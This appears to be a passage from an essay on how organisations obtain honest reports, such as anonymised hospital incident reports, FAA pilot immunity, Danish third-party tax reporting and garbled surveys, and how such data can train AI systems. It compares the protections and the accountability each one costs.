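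A hospital could send incident reports to an outside body, which would remove the names and train the AI on them. Managers would have to judge nurses on other evidence, and could no longer see from the reports that one nurse had made the same mistake six times. On a small ward, the shift can still identify a nurse. Removing the time and the ward would protect her better, but the model can't learn when and where errors happen without those details.

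The immunity may also skew which mistakes people report. Suppose a pilot counts a suspension as a loss of 30 units, and there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out about her mistake some other way. A report is then worth 3 units to her. If nobody else could have noticed, the report is worth nothing to her, and she files it only if she wants to help. A model trained on the reports could therefore get too few examples of mistakes that only one person knows about. The FAA believes that confidentiality increases the flow of information, but its rules apply to everyone, so there is no comparison group for measuring the increase.

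### The case for checking instead

Denmark's tax system suggests that an organisation may not need to win people's trust if it can get the same facts from somebody else. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the rest unaudited. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had reported, but substantial for income that only the taxpayers reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income.

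The next year, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits changed how much income people declared when nobody else reported it. They had no effect on what people declared when third parties also reported the income, where there was little cheating to correct.

The same people were honest about their wages and less honest about income that only they could report, so their character can't explain the difference. In the hospital, pharmacy records could provide the independent check that the employer provided in Denmark. If a ward's medicine cabinet logs every dose it releases, a nurse gains little by leaving a double dose out of her report. Likewise, a developer training a coding assistant can run the code instead of relying only on a rater's opinion.

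Third-party reporting works when the third party knows the truth and has no reason to hide it. An employer who pays in cash may, like the worker, prefer to keep the wages secret. A company that sells an AI rating system is a poor choice to verify records that make its product look good. Many important reports also have no second source. A medicine cabinet can't record that a nurse almost gave the wrong drug but stopped herself, and only the user knows whether a chatbot's reply felt cruel.

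More checking also means more monitoring, which may lead people to keep information out of the record instead of recording it accurately. Whether it does depends on what the hospital punishes. A nurse has a reason to get around the cabinet's log if every error it shows lowers her rating, but honesty becomes her safest choice if the hospital punishes only the errors she failed to report. Confidential reporting and verification can then support each other, as they partly do in aviation, where immunity is valuable to a pilot only because the FAA might find out anyway.

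### Which protection fits which report

| What the organisation wants to know | Suitable protection | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that leave a trace, such as doses given | Third-party records and random audits | Monitoring grows, and problems that leave no trace get less attention |
| A person's own honest mistakes | Confidential reports to a separate body, with limited immunity | Managers can't use the reports to discipline anyone or to spot repeated mistakes |
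| Misconduct by someone powerful | Hard garbling | A report can't justify serious action against one person |
| Opinions with no answer key | Peer prediction, with experts checking a random sample | Raters may get paid for a shared bias, and nobody can say who was right |
| Patterns in many people's data | Differential privacy | A single serious warning has almost no effect on the result |

Workers' private know-how needs a different approach, because sharing it means giving away something valuable. Giving workers ownership of their data and paying them completion bonuses both address this problem. Where none of these protections is practical, a developer can give less weight to data that people can easily manipulate, or use medians to limit the influence of raters with extreme demands.

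Some of the protections conflict. A company can't pay a rater for the quality of her answer without linking the answer to her, and the outside body in the aviation model can't return a name strip to someone who reported anonymously. Hard garbling also prevents follow-up questions, since the investigator doesn't know who has anything to tell. Boudreau and colleagues asked workers who reported harassment without garbling whether they had also complained to the factory, but couldn't ask the workers in the garbling group.

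An organisation can avoid some of these conflicts by using one protection to decide where to apply another. Suppose a garbled survey suggests that several nurses in one surgical department have seen a surgeon operate drunk. The director doesn't know which nurses or which surgeon, and the survey alone would not justify suspending anyone, but she could introduce random alcohol tests for every surgeon in the department. A positive test would be evidence against one surgeon without revealing which nurses had spoken up. The tests would also inconvenience the sober surgeons, who had done nothing to deserve them.
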